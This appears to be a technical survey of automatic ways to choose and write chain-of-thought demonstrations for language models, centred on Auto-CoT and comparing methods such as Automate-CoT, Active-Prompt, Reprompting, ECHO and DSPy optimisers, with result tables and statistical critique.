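Here $e(q)$ is the embedding of question $q$, $C_i$ is the set of questions in cluster $i$, and $\mu_i$ is the average of their embeddings. Different starting centres can lead to different clusters.

Each demonstration must pass three filters. The question may have at most 60 tokens, and the rationale may have at most five steps, counted by line breaks. On arithmetic datasets with numerical answers, the demonstration must also have an answer that appears in the rationale. The length limits favour simple problems, because wrong demonstrations tended to have long questions and rationales. The third filter removes cases where the rationale leads to one number but the final answer is another.

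The released code, Amazon Science's *auto-cot*, counts words separated by spaces instead of tokens. It requires the rationale to end with a full stop and the answer to appear in the rationale's last sentence or last ten words. For last-letter concatenation, it allows seven steps instead of five. The code also reads its rationales from a file in which the model has already answered every question in the dataset. The algorithm needs far fewer calls to the model, since it can stop working on a cluster as soon as one question passes.

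People still make a few decisions for each task, such as how many demonstrations to include. Zhang and colleagues used the same numbers as Wei and colleagues: eight for most datasets, seven for CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge), six for StrategyQA, and four each for AQuA and last letters. They used the same prompt for every test question in a dataset.

### A worked example

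In this example, the pool has six questions and $k$ is 2. Three are the chef questions. The other three involve equal groups: Bianca fills 5 shelves with mystery books and 4 with picture books, with 8 books on each shelf; Zoe buys 3 country albums and 5 pop albums, with 3 songs on each; and 5 members of a trivia team score 4 points each. The clusters, distances and rejection below are invented, but the model wrote both rationales used in the prompt.

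K-means puts the chef questions in one cluster and the rest in the other. In the second cluster, Bianca's question is closest to the centre. Suppose the model's rationale for it has seven lines. That exceeds the filter's limit of five steps, so the algorithm moves on to Zoe's question. The model writes that Zoe got 3 × 3 = 9 songs from the country albums and 5 × 3 = 15 from the pop albums, 24 in total. The question is short, the rationale is within the limit, and the rationale ends with the answer, 24, so the algorithm uses this question and rationale as the first demonstration.

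In the chef cluster, the question with 9 potatoes lies closest to the centre. The model wrongly answers 21 minutes, but this demonstration also passes the filters because the question and rationale are short and the rationale ends with 21. The filters can check that the answer agrees with the rationale, but they have no correct answer to compare it with.

The finished prompt contains Zoe's question with its rationale and "The answer is 24", the chef's question with its rationale and "The answer is 21", and then a new question. The new question asks how many cages a pet shop needs if it has 64 puppies, sells 28 and puts the rest in cages of 4. Zhang shows a longer prompt that includes both demonstrations, and the model correctly calculates that 64 - 28 = 36 puppies remain and that they need 36 / 4 = 9 cages.

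### Questions that arrive in batches

The standard algorithm needs all its questions before it can answer the first. Zhang and colleagues also tested a streaming version, Auto-CoT*, that builds its pool as small batches of questions arrive.

1. The pool $\mathcal{M}_0$ starts empty.
2. The model answers the first batch with zero-shot chain of thought. Each question goes into the pool with the reasoning and answer that the model wrote.
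3. For every later batch $b$, the algorithm builds demonstrations from the existing pool $\mathcal{M}_{b-1}$, the model answers the batch with them, and the new questions and answers join the pool.

With $m$ questions in a batch, and $c_i^{(b)}$ for the reasoning and answer to question $q_i^{(b)}$, the pool grows like this:

$$\mathcal{M}_b = \mathcal{M}_{b-1} \cup \{(q_1^{(b)}, c_1^{(b)}), \dots, (q_m^{(b)}, c_m^{(b)})\}$$

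On MultiArith, with batches of 30 questions, accuracy on the first batch was necessarily the same as with zero-shot chain of thought. From the second batch on, accuracy was comparable to that with manual demonstrations, even though the second batch had only 30 earlier questions to draw on, fewer than four per cluster.

Zhang's slides go further, describing the streaming version as better than manual demonstrations from the second batch onward. Batches of 30 are too small to support that, because a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. The experiment also does not show whether mistakes could spread from batch to batch on a harder dataset, where later rationales would be based on earlier ones that were more often wrong.

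### Results on ten datasets

Zhang and colleagues ran the main experiments between July and September 2022 with text-davinci-002. In the table, AddSub and SingleEq contain easy arithmetic problems, and SVAMP contains short word problems that vary the wording and structure of existing ones. "Answers only" means few-shot prompting without rationales. Scores are percentages.

| Dataset | Questions | Answers only | Zero-shot chain of thought | Manual | Auto-CoT |
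|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 600 | 33.8 | 78.7 | 91.7 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 47.9 |
| AddSub | 395 | 83.3 | 74.7 | 81.3 | 84.8 |
| AQuA | 254 | 24.8 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 36.5 |
| SingleEq | 508 | 82.7 | 78.7 | 86.6 | 87.0 |
| SVAMP | 1,000 | 65.7 | 63.7 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 79.5 | 64.6 | 73.5 | 74.4 |
| StrategyQA | 2,290 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 65.4 | 65.4 |
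| Last letters | 500 | 0.2 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 59.7 |
| Coin flips | 500 | 57.2 | 91.4 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Auto-CoT beat zero-shot chain of thought on every dataset, by about 8 points on average, which is the most solid result in the table. The model wrote the demonstrations itself using zero-shot chain of thought, and it did considerably better with these demonstrations in its prompt than with zero-shot chain of thought alone.

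Auto-CoT scored about one point higher on average than manual demonstrations. On the two common-sense datasets, plain question-answer pairs scored highest, which fits the later finding that written steps add little outside mathematics and logic.

The comparison was also run on three datasets with Codex (code-davinci-002), an OpenAI model trained on code:

| Method | MultiArith | GSM8K | AddSub |
|---|---|---|---|
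| Zero-shot chain of thought | 64.8 | 31.8 | 65.6 |
| Manual | 96.8 | 59.4 | 84.6 |
| Auto-CoT | 93.2 | 62.8 | 91.9 |

Here manual demonstrations scored 3.6 points higher than Auto-CoT on MultiArith, a gap of about 22 questions, which is more than sampling error would normally produce. Auto-CoT scored higher on GSM8K and AddSub. However, Wei and colleagues had reported higher scores for manual demonstrations on the same model, 63.1% on GSM8K and 89.1% on AddSub. Compared with those scores, Auto-CoT's lead on GSM8K disappears and its lead on AddSub shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.8.

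### Does Auto-CoT beat manual demonstrations?

Zhang and colleagues wrote in their preprint that Auto-CoT "consistently matches or exceeds" manual demonstrations. There is good evidence that it performs as well as they do, but only weak evidence that it performs better.

The lead on GSM8K is one point. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.479 \times 0.521}{1319}} \approx 0.014$$

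or 1.4 points, so a difference of one point could easily come from the particular questions in the test set. The lead on MultiArith, 0.3 points, is two questions. Among the ten datasets, only the 2.7-point lead on coin flips is clearly larger than sampling error, and Wei and colleagues had already found that scores on this task could vary a lot with the choice of demonstrations.

Another problem is that Zhang and colleagues took their baselines from earlier papers instead of rerunning them alongside Auto-CoT. The scores for manually written demonstrations come from Wei and colleagues. Kojima and colleagues got slightly higher scores with the same demonstrations (93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K). Auto-CoT scores lower than this on both datasets, so which method comes out ahead depends on which published baseline is used.

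Still, Auto-CoT came out ahead on nine datasets and level on the tenth, which is unlikely to be pure luck. At least two things other than the quality of the rationales could explain a small real advantage. First, five of the six arithmetic datasets shared one set of manual demonstrations, while Auto-CoT built a new set from each dataset's own questions. Second, in Amazon Science's code, the Auto-CoT prompt ends with "Let's think step by step" and the manual prompt doesn't. Auto-CoT's demonstrations for GSM8K also all begin with that sentence. When Kojima and colleagues added it to the start of each manual rationale, accuracy rose from 48.7% to 51.5% on GSM8K but barely changed on MultiArith. A fair comparison would put the same sentence in both prompts.

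In the abstract of the conference version, Zhang and colleagues describe Auto-CoT as "on par" with manual demonstrations. That is a better summary of the results, and matching manual demonstrations is enough for the method's purpose, which was to save people the work of writing them.

### What the filters catch

To test the filters, Zhang and colleagues built the demonstrations for each of the ten datasets three times with the filters and three times without. The datasets need 69 demonstrations in total. On average, about 27 had wrong rationales without the filters and about 11 with them.

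Most of the improvement came from arithmetic and symbolic tasks. Wrong demonstrations fell from 5 to 1.7 out of 8 on AddSub, from 3.3 to 0.7 out of 8 on SVAMP, and from 3 to 0 out of 4 on last letters. The filters had little effect on the common-sense datasets, where wrong demonstrations fell from 3.3 to 2.7 out of 7 on CommonsenseQA and stayed at 2.3 out of 6 on StrategyQA. This makes sense because the check on the answer applies only to arithmetic, and a short rationale about everyday facts can easily be wrong.

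On GSM8K the filters reduced the number of wrong demonstrations from 3 to 1.7 out of eight. One that got through is about Sloane, who counts 100 customers entering a shop on the first day and 50 more than that on the second. The total by the third day is 500, and the question is how many she counted on the third day. The first two days account for 100 + 150 = 250 customers, which leaves 250 for the third. The model correctly worked out 150 for the second day, but then gave the total of 500 as the count for the third day.

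This demonstration passes all the filters because the question has 46 words, the rationale is short, and the rationale's last sentence contains the number 500. A second of the eight demonstrations in this GSM8K prompt is also wrong. Laurel gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at her baby shower and 15 from her mother, which makes 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. The model left out the first 24 and answered 63.

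The check on the answer doesn't apply to AQuA, because its answers are letters, and one AQuA demonstration contains the kind of mismatch between rationale and answer that the check was designed to stop. The model concluded that a man called John had 100 rupees, claimed that this was one of the options, and chose D. Option D was 26, and the correct answer was 60.

### Central questions and wrong answers

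A separate experiment on MultiArith tested the rule that the question closest to the centre of each cluster comes first. Zhang and colleagues used only demonstrations with correct answers, to keep mistakes from affecting the comparison. Accuracy was 93.7% with the questions closest to the centre, 89.2% with random questions from each cluster, and 88.7% with the questions furthest from the centre.

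These figures complicate Zhang and colleagues' explanation of the method's success, which stresses diversity. Random questions from the whole dataset, with the model's mistakes left in, scored 86.2%. Taking a random question from each cluster and removing the mistakes raised that by 3 points, and choosing the most central questions instead added another 4.5. On this dataset, then, typical questions may have mattered at least as much as varied ones. Each gap is small enough that it would be worth repeating the experiment on other datasets before relying on this ranking.

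Wrong answers in the demonstrations, by contrast, seem to have reduced Auto-CoT's accuracy only slightly on MultiArith. In the main experiment, where the demonstrations included any mistakes the filters missed, it scored 92.0%, 1.7 points below the version whose demonstrations all had correct answers.

Zhang and colleagues tested this tolerance by varying the share of wrong demonstrations from 12.5% to 50%. They compared Auto-CoT with a method that takes all its demonstrations at random from the cluster containing the test question. Auto-CoT's accuracy fell less than the other method's, and did not fall significantly even when half of the demonstrations were wrong. This agrees with the chef example, since several mistakes on the same kind of problem can teach the model a consistent wrong procedure, while mistakes on different kinds of problem have little in common.

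The tolerance for wrong demonstrations has limits. It was measured on a dataset of short, easy problems, and each wrong demonstration still had a rationale that fit its question and an answer that fit its rationale. Shuffling those parts between demonstrations reduced accuracy far more.

### The chance of a prompt without mistakes

Zhang and colleagues also support clustering with a calculation. They write that if every question the model gets wrong falls in the same cluster, and Auto-CoT takes one question from each of eight clusters, the chance of getting eight correct demonstrations is higher than 7/8, or 87.5%.

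That figure is the answer to a different question. Under their assumption, the seven demonstrations from the other clusters are certain to be correct, so at least 87.5% of the demonstrations in every prompt are correct. Whether all eight are correct depends entirely on the one from the bad cluster. If the algorithm picks it at random and the model gets a share $\varepsilon$ of that cluster wrong, then

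$$P(\text{all 8 correct}) = 1^7 \times (1 - \varepsilon) = 1 - \varepsilon$$

With the 52.3% error rate measured in the worst MultiArith cluster, the chance is 47.7%. It would reach 87.5% only if the model got at most one in eight of that cluster's questions wrong, an error rate too low to make the cluster much of a problem.

Clustering still helps in this calculation. If the algorithm picked eight questions at random from the whole dataset, where 21.3% of the answers are wrong, the chance that all eight were correct would be about

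$$(1 - 0.213)^8 \approx 0.15$$

So clustering would roughly triple the chance of a prompt without mistakes, from 15% to 48%, before any filtering.

The assumption that all the errors fall in one cluster doesn't hold, however. If it did, no prompt could contain more than one wrong demonstration, but without the filters the average was 1.3 on MultiArith, 3 on GSM8K and 5 on AddSub. The errors were concentrated in some clusters but also occurred in others, so the filters had many to remove. With the filters, the three MultiArith prompts contained one wrong demonstration in total.

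### Questions without labels

Auto-CoT doesn't need correct answers, but it does need a pool of questions similar to the ones it will have to answer. If correct answers were available, an easier way to keep mistakes out of the demonstrations would be to discard every rationale that ends in a wrong answer. Someone with only one question of a given kind can't use Auto-CoT but could still write a few demonstrations by hand.

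In the experiments, the pool was the test set with the answers removed, so the demonstrations were chosen to represent exactly the questions being tested. This is realistic for someone with a large batch of questions to process, but less so for someone who has to prepare a prompt in advance. The released code also doesn't skip the questions used as demonstrations, so when the model is tested on them, the prompt already contains its earlier answers. Each dataset has at most eight such questions, so this can barely have changed the scores.

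Choosing central questions and short rationales also produces easy demonstrations. In *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data* (2023), k-means generally beat manual demonstrations but scored 2.6 points below a method that learns which demonstrations to use. Most of the questions it selected from GSM8K took around three or four steps, so the prompt had few examples of harder problems. *CDW-CoT* objects instead that a single prompt may not suit all the questions in a varied dataset.

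## Other automatic ways to choose and write demonstrations

Auto-CoT chooses questions by the similarity of their embeddings, without checking whether the model can answer them. Other methods use signals such as whether an answer is correct, how many steps a rationale has, or how much the model's sampled answers disagree. Some need a set of questions labeled with correct answers. Building a prompt takes from zero to about 20,000 model calls, depending on the method.

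### Correct answers and learned selection

Automate-CoT, the method in *Automatic Prompt Augmentation and Selection with Chain-of-Thought from Labeled Data*, uses labels to remove demonstrations with wrong answers and then learns which of the remaining ones to use:

1. **Generate.** The model writes a rationale and an answer for each labelled question, prompted by a few hand-written demonstrations or by "Let's think step by step."
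2. **Discard.** The method drops every rationale that ends in a wrong answer and keeps a pool of 100 demonstrations.
3. **Select.** Each place in the prompt has its own probability distribution over the pool. The method samples several prompts from these distributions, tests them on 100 training questions and adjusts the probabilities.

The adjustment uses a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning that needs only the model's outputs, not access to its parameters. Let $p_i$ be the distribution for place $i$, and let $T^{(1)},\dots,T^{(I)}$ be the sampled prompts. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is its average over the sampled prompts. The estimated gradient is

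$$g_i = \frac{1}{I-1}\sum_{k=1}^{I}\left(\mathcal{L}(T^{(k)}) - \bar{\mathcal{L}}\right)\nabla_{p_i}\log P(t_i^{(k)})$$

where $t_i^{(k)}$ is the demonstration in place $i$ of prompt $k$. Moving $p_i$ against this gradient makes a demonstration more likely if it appeared in prompts with below-average loss. The output is one fixed prompt, chosen by its accuracy on another 100 labelled questions. The paper's cost estimate implies about 3,300 calls for three passes over the training questions, in addition to the calls that build the pool.

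Automate-CoT's 2.6-point lead over clustering is an average over eleven datasets on gpt-3.5-turbo (76.4% against 73.8%). The lead on GSM8K was only 1.6 points, and the clustering baseline was the paper's own version, not Auto-CoT itself. In a separate test on text-davinci-002, Automate-CoT started without hand-written demonstrations, as Auto-CoT does. Even with labels and several thousand calls, it scored about the same as Auto-CoT, with 49.1% against 48.9% on GSM8K and 59.3% against 59.7% on last letters.

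Checking the final answer is also a weak test of a rationale when only two answers are possible. One demonstration that Automate-CoT selected for StrategyQA asks whether a moose would be too much for a minotaur to devour whole. The model wrote that a moose and a minotaur each weigh about 1,000 pounds, and concluded that the answer is yes. That answer matched the label, so the rationale stayed in the prompt even though the model had invented the minotaur's weight.

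### The number of steps

Auto-CoT's length limits favour short rationales. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, instead chose the training examples whose rationales had the most steps, counting each line as one step. Where a dataset had no rationales, they chose the longest questions and wrote rationales by hand. Choosing examples this way takes no model calls.

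On GSM8K, the eight selected demonstrations averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 for the hand-written ones from Wei and colleagues. Accuracy on text-davinci-002 was 55.4% with the long demonstrations, 48.1% with the hand-written ones and 49.7% with random training examples. The largest reported gain was 18 points, on the MathQA dataset with code-davinci-002. But random examples from MathQA were enough to gain 11 of those points, probably because they resembled the test questions more closely than the hand-written demonstrations did.

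Longer rationales also make the prompt longer, which could by itself improve accuracy. To test this, Fu and colleagues compared eight GSM8K demonstrations of nine steps each with 24 demonstrations of three steps each, so that both prompts had 72 steps. On 200 validation questions, the model scored 58.5% with the long demonstrations and 51% with the short ones, a gap of about 15 questions.

Typical examples, which had helped Auto-CoT on MultiArith, were also tested on the same validation questions. Choosing the questions nearest the centre of the whole dataset scored 92.0% on MultiArith, compared with 86.5% for random examples. On GSM8K it scored 52.0%, compared with 52.5%. The benefit therefore did not carry over to the harder dataset, although this version took all eight examples from the centre of the dataset instead of one from each cluster.

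The Automate-CoT experiments cast doubt on the long demonstrations too. With eight nine-step demonstrations, code-davinci-002 scored 59.4% on GSM8K, below the 61.8% it reached with hand-written ones. The long demonstrations helped on questions that needed seven steps (16 of 40 correct, compared with 10) but hurt on those that needed two (69.6% correct, compared with 82.5%). Fu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.6 points on the same model. The two experiments used different examples and prompt formats, and format can matter almost as much as selection. In Fu and colleagues' validation runs, changing "Q:" to "Question:" added 4 points and the complex examples added 5.5.

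Fu and colleagues applied the same idea to self-consistency by sampling 50 chains of thought and taking the majority answer among only the longest 30 or 40. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 72.6% with text-davinci-002 and from 82.6% to 82.9% with code-davinci-002, so nearly all of the benefit came from ordinary voting.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

If people are going to write a few rationales, they could write them for the questions that the model finds hardest. Active-Prompt, from Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, finds these questions without labels. The model answers each question in a pool $k$ times, and the method counts the number of different final answers, $h$. The disagreement score is

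$$u = \frac{h}{k}$$

Suppose that the model answers two of the earlier word problems ten times each. For the chef's remaining potatoes it gives 63 minutes eight times and 135 twice. For the shop's third-day customers it gives 250 four times, 500 three times, 150 twice and 400 once. The scores are

$$u_{\text{potatoes}} = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2 \qquad\qquad u_{\text{customers}} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.4$$

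Active-Prompt would therefore ask a person to write a rationale for the question about customers. The score ignores how often each answer occurs, which is a problem for yes-or-no questions. A five-five split scores 0.2, and so does a nine-one split. Entropy separates them, where $f_a$ is the share of samples with answer $a$:

$$H = -\sum_a f_a \ln f_a$$

The even split has an entropy of 0.69 and the uneven one 0.33. Diao and colleagues used entropy as an alternative to disagreement. They also tried asking the model how confident it was, but this worked badly because the model was overconfident. None of these measures can find a question that the model gets wrong in the same way every time, since ten identical wrong answers look the same as ten identical correct ones.

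With ten samples for each of up to 1,000 questions, selection takes up to 10,000 model calls. The output is a fixed prompt of four to eight demonstrations with rationales written by people. On GSM8K, the dataset's existing solutions gave slightly higher accuracy than newly written ones (84.0% against 82.2%).

On GSM8K with text-davinci-002, Active-Prompt scored 48.4% and Auto-CoT 47.9% when text-davinci-002 selected Active-Prompt's questions and answered without voting. The main results show a much larger gap, with Active-Prompt at 73.2%, but that score came from a vote over 40 samples, while Auto-CoT's came from a single answer. Active-Prompt also used questions that were difficult for code-davinci-002, a different model.

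In a fairer comparison, the same person wrote rationales for both randomly chosen and uncertain questions, and voting was used in both cases. On code-davinci-002, average accuracy over eight datasets was 79.4% with random questions, 80.9% with questions selected by disagreement and 81.6% with questions selected by entropy. Choosing uncertain questions seems to improve accuracy by about two points rather than twenty-five.

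### Rewriting the demonstrations

A method can also keep the questions and improve the rationales. Xu, Banburski-Fahey and Jojic (2023), in *Reprompting*, started with 20 labelled questions and had the model rewrite the rationales thousands of times:

1. The model writes a first rationale for each question without demonstrations.
2. The algorithm picks one question at random, and five others whose current rationales serve as demonstrations.
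3. The model writes a new rationale and answer for the picked question.
4. If the answer is correct, the new rationale replaces the old one. If it is wrong, the algorithm rejects it with a probability of 99%.
5. The algorithm repeats steps 2 to 4 until accuracy on the training questions stops rising, or for at most 20,000 rounds.

The algorithm adapts Gibbs sampling, a statistical method that draws a set of related variables by updating one at a time while holding the others fixed. Here the variables are the rationales. A way of reasoning that helps the model solve other questions tends to spread through the set, because the model imitates it when writing new rationales. At the end, the algorithm tests each demonstration individually and keeps the five that give the best accuracy on the training questions.

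Keeping an occasional wrong solution improved accuracy. On three tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks that earlier language models did poorly on, average accuracy was 85.6% when the algorithm rejected 99% of wrong solutions, 77.8% when it rejected all of them, and 61.0% when it rejected none. A flawed rationale can contain a good strategy, such as starting with a puzzle's most definite clues, which the model then carries out correctly on another question.

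On five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 83.0% with Reprompting, 70.1% with human-written demonstrations and 72.2% with an adapted Auto-CoT. Xu and colleagues had changed Auto-CoT to choose its demonstrations by training accuracy instead of clustering, so the 72.2% result doesn't measure the original method.

On fifteen further tasks, Reprompting beat human-written demonstrations by about 8 points on average. Recommending films, finding translation errors and sorting words account for nearly 7 of those 8 points. On all three, the human-written demonstrations scored below a prompt with no demonstrations. On the other twelve tasks the average gain was 1.7 points, and on one set of pre-algebra problems Reprompting scored 10 points lower than the human-written demonstrations.

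A full run cost about $80 on gpt-3.5-turbo and $800 on text-davinci-003. The resulting prompt may also be specific to one model. The best prompt for a geometric shapes task scored 72.8% on gpt-3.5-turbo, the model it was developed for, but 53.6% on text-davinci-003.

ECHO, introduced in *Self-Harmonized Chain of Thought* (Jin and Lu, 2024), rewrites demonstrations without using labels. It starts with the same clustering and zero-shot chain of thought as Auto-CoT. The model then rewrites each rationale in turn, with all the other demonstrations in the prompt. After a few rounds, the rationales share a style and a way of setting out the solution. For $k$ demonstrations and $T$ rounds, rewriting takes $T \cdot k$ calls. On GSM8K, four rounds added 5.8% to the number of calls needed to answer the test questions.

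After one round, ECHO averaged 80.9% with gpt-3.5-turbo on the ten datasets used to test Auto-CoT, compared with 79.2% for Auto-CoT and 80.9% for manual demonstrations. After four rounds with a larger set of demonstrations, ECHO averaged 82.0%. That score is probably a little high, because four rounds was chosen by comparing scores on these benchmarks.

When Jin and Lu repeatedly used demonstrations to improve the model's rationales, accuracy peaked after a few rounds and then declined. This contradicts their argument that if the process improves the rationales once, repeating it should keep improving them or at least do no harm. By round 32, the model was combining several steps into one complicated equation. A shared style also suits only similar questions. When Jin and Lu mixed arithmetic questions from GSM8K with yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, accuracy on the arithmetic fell from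 78.1% to 74.2%.

With GPT-4o on GSM8K, ECHO scored 92.4%, and the bare instruction to think step by step scored 92.3%.

### A different prompt for each question

All the methods so far produce one prompt for a whole dataset. *CDW-CoT* combines clustering with learned selection to produce a different prompt for each question. It takes 40 candidate demonstrations from the clusters and uses labelled questions to learn a separate probability distribution over them for every cluster. A new question gets a mixture of these distributions, weighted by its distance $d_i$ from the centre of each cluster:

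$$w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j/\tau}} \qquad\qquad p = \sum_i w_i\,p^{(i)}$$

The parameter $\tau$, set to 0.3, controls how strongly the nearest cluster dominates. If a question lies 0.6 from one centre and 0.9 from another, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. The method then draws four to six demonstrations from $p$ and puts them before the question. Each training pass tests five sampled prompts on every training question. About 85% of the dataset is used for training and validation.

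The reported gains over manual demonstrations average 25.3 points on Llama 2 13B and 15.7 on Llama 3 8B. On Llama 2, a version without clusters, which learned one distribution for the whole dataset, averaged 60.9%, compared with 66.2% for the full method and 40.8% for manual demonstrations. Most of the gain on that model therefore did not come from fitting the prompt to each question.

The test sets were also tiny, with only 39 questions for AQuA. On Llama 2, the full method scored 35.9% on AQuA and the best baseline scored 30.31%. No whole number of correct answers out of 39 gives 30.31%, but 77 out of AQuA's full 254 does, so the baseline was probably tested on all 254 questions and the full method on a different set. Even if both had answered the same 39 questions, a 5.6-point lead would be about two more correct answers.

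Analogical prompting tailors the demonstrations to each question without using a dataset. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, told the model to recall three to five relevant problems, explain their solutions and then solve the original one. For a question about the chance that both pilots on a flight get fish for dinner, gpt-3.5-turbo wrote three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container, solved them and then gave the right answer, 1/5. The method needs only one call per question and no labels, but the model has to write new demonstrations each time.

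On gpt-3.5-turbo, analogical prompting scored 77.8% on GSM8K, against 75.8% for zero-shot chain of thought and 76.7% for five labelled demonstrations. The gain was larger on MATH, where the scores were 37.3%, 33.9% and 34.9% in the same order. MATH contains competition problems from many branches of mathematics, so a fixed prompt is less likely to match the question. Weak models could not invent useful problems. On GSM8K, text-davinci-001 scored 9% with analogical prompting and 11% with similar examples retrieved from the training set, while the stronger text-davinci-003 scored 61% and 57%.

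It is less clear that the invented problems caused the gain. Yasunaga and colleagues read the model's output for 50 questions it answered correctly and 50 it got wrong. The invented problems were relevant and correctly solved in 35 of the successes, but also in 28 of the failures. In the other 15 successes, they were irrelevant or wrongly solved.

### Searching instructions and demonstrations together

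Prompts also contain instructions, and the best demonstrations may depend on them. DSPy, an open-source framework from Stanford, treats both as settings to tune. A developer writes a program made of one or more model calls and supplies a metric $\mu$ that scores its output. An optimiser then looks for the instructions $\iota$ and demonstrations $D$ with the highest average score on a set of examples:

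$$\max_{\iota,\,D}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mu\big(\Phi_{\iota,D}(x_j),\,y_j\big)$$

Here $\Phi_{\iota,D}(x_j)$ is the program's output for example $x_j$, and $y_j$ is whatever the metric needs to judge it, such as the correct answer.

MIPROv2, one of DSPy's optimisers, first runs the program on training examples and keeps the runs that score well as candidate demonstrations. Automate-CoT builds its pool in a similar way, but a run in MIPROv2 can include several model calls. A language model then drafts candidate instructions from a description of the program and the data. Finally, MIPROv2 tests combinations of instructions and demonstrations on small batches of examples. It chooses each combination by Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model of the scores so far. The user sets the number of trials, and the compute needed depends on that number.

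GEPA, released in 2025, focuses on instructions. It runs the program on a few examples, then has a language model rewrite the instruction using the full record of each run and written feedback on what went wrong. GEPA keeps the new version if it scores better on the same examples. It also keeps any version that is the best so far on at least one validation example, even if other versions have a higher average, because it may contain a useful rule that they lack.

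GEPA's developers reported in 2025 that it beat MIPROv2 overall on both models they tested, Qwen3 8B and GPT-4.1 mini. It also beat a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's parameters, with up to 35 times fewer runs of the program. GEPA used only instructions in this comparison, while MIPROv2 could also use demonstrations. The tasks included answering questions from several documents and following detailed formatting rules, so the result is weak evidence about arithmetic.

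### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Several of these papers tested the demonstrations from Wei and colleagues on GSM8K with a model called gpt-3.5-turbo. The Automate-CoT paper reports 63.1% accuracy, and Jin and Lu report 77.9%. Diao and colleagues report 80.1% for the March 2023 version of the model and 74.2% for the June version. Accuracy with the same demonstrations therefore varies by 17 points, more than any of these papers' methods gained over manual demonstrations on GSM8K with that model.

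The methods also use very different amounts of data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that complexity-based prompting scored higher than Reprompting on GSM8K, but note that it could choose from about 7,500 examples with human-written solutions, while Reprompting had 20 questions with answers. A method's lead over a baseline is informative only if both were run on the same model version and questions, with the same amount of labelled data and voting.

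| Method | Signal | What it needs | Calls to build the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automate-CoT | Correct answers, then loss on training questions | A few hundred labelled questions | About 3,300, plus the pool |
| Complexity-based prompting | Number of steps | Existing rationales, or people to write about eight | None |
| Active-Prompt | Disagreement among samples | Unlabelled questions, and people to write 4–8 rationales | Up to 10,000 |
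| Reprompting | Correct answers | 20 labelled questions | Up to about 20,000 |
| ECHO | The other demonstrations | Unlabelled questions | First rationales, plus $T \cdot k$ |
| CDW-CoT | Loss on training questions, and distance to clusters | Labels for most of the dataset | Five per training question in each pass |
| Analogical prompting | Problems the model recalls | Only the question | None, but a longer answer each time |
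| MIPROv2 | Score on a metric | Examples and a metric | Set by the user |
| GEPA | Score and written feedback | Examples, a metric and feedback | Set by the user |

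## What demonstrations contribute in older and newer models

Researchers test what a model uses from a demonstration by corrupting one part of it, such as the rationale or the answer, and leaving the rest unchanged. The results in 2022 seemed to conflict, because mismatched parts made a prompt ineffective but faulty reasoning made it only slightly less effective.

### Mismatched parts and invalid reasoning

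Zhang and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 hand-written demonstrations for MultiArith in which they had shuffled only the questions, only the rationales or only the answers, so that each shuffled part appeared in the wrong demonstration.

| Shuffled part | Parts that still match | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 91.7 |
| Questions | Rationale and answer | 73.8 |
| Rationales | Question and answer | 43.8 |
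| Answers | Question and rationale | 17.0 |

Accuracy fell least when each answer stayed with its reasoning. With shuffled answers, the model did worse than the 33.8% it scored with plain question-answer pairs, probably because it copied the pattern of the eight rationales, which each ended in an unrelated number. Something similar happened with a demonstration the model had written itself, about pastries at a bake sale, which broke off mid-equation and then gave 29 as the answer. With this demonstration in the prompt, the model answered a question about potatoes with an equation that reached no result, followed by "72 minutes".

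Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, kept the parts of each demonstration together but made the reasoning invalid. One demonstration asks how many chocolates Leah and her sister have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to find that the sister had 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39. The final answer is still correct, but the rationale doesn't support it.

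On 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5% with eight rationales like this, 48.5% with valid ones and 15.4% with no rationales. Wang, Min and colleagues describe this as keeping over 80% of the performance. The share of the gain that survived is a little lower:

$$\frac{39.5 - 15.4}{48.5 - 15.4} \approx 0.73$$

On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that require combining facts, the same calculation gives 0.76.

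Validity did matter somewhat. The two prompts led to different results on 196 of the 800 questions, and valid rationales did better on 134 of them. That split is far too uneven to be chance, although Wang, Min and colleagues cite the other 62 questions as evidence that validity has no strong connection with output quality.

When the model reached a correct answer after invalid demonstrations, its own steps were almost always sound, so it had not copied the bad logic. It must have learned to solve such problems during training, and the demonstrations mainly prompted it to write a solution.

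The invalid rationales worked because they kept two other properties. They were relevant, meaning that they used the question's own numbers and people and appeared to work towards what it asked. They were also coherent, because each step came after the ones it used. Wang, Min and colleagues tested both properties by starting from valid rationales and damaging the numbers, the wording, or both:

| Damage | Numbers only | Wording only | Both |
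|---|---|---|---|
| Steps out of order | 35.8 | 25.8 | 23.1 |
| Unrelated to the question | 27.5 | 32.8 | 11.0 |

With rationales wholly unrelated to their questions, the model scored lower than with no rationales at all.

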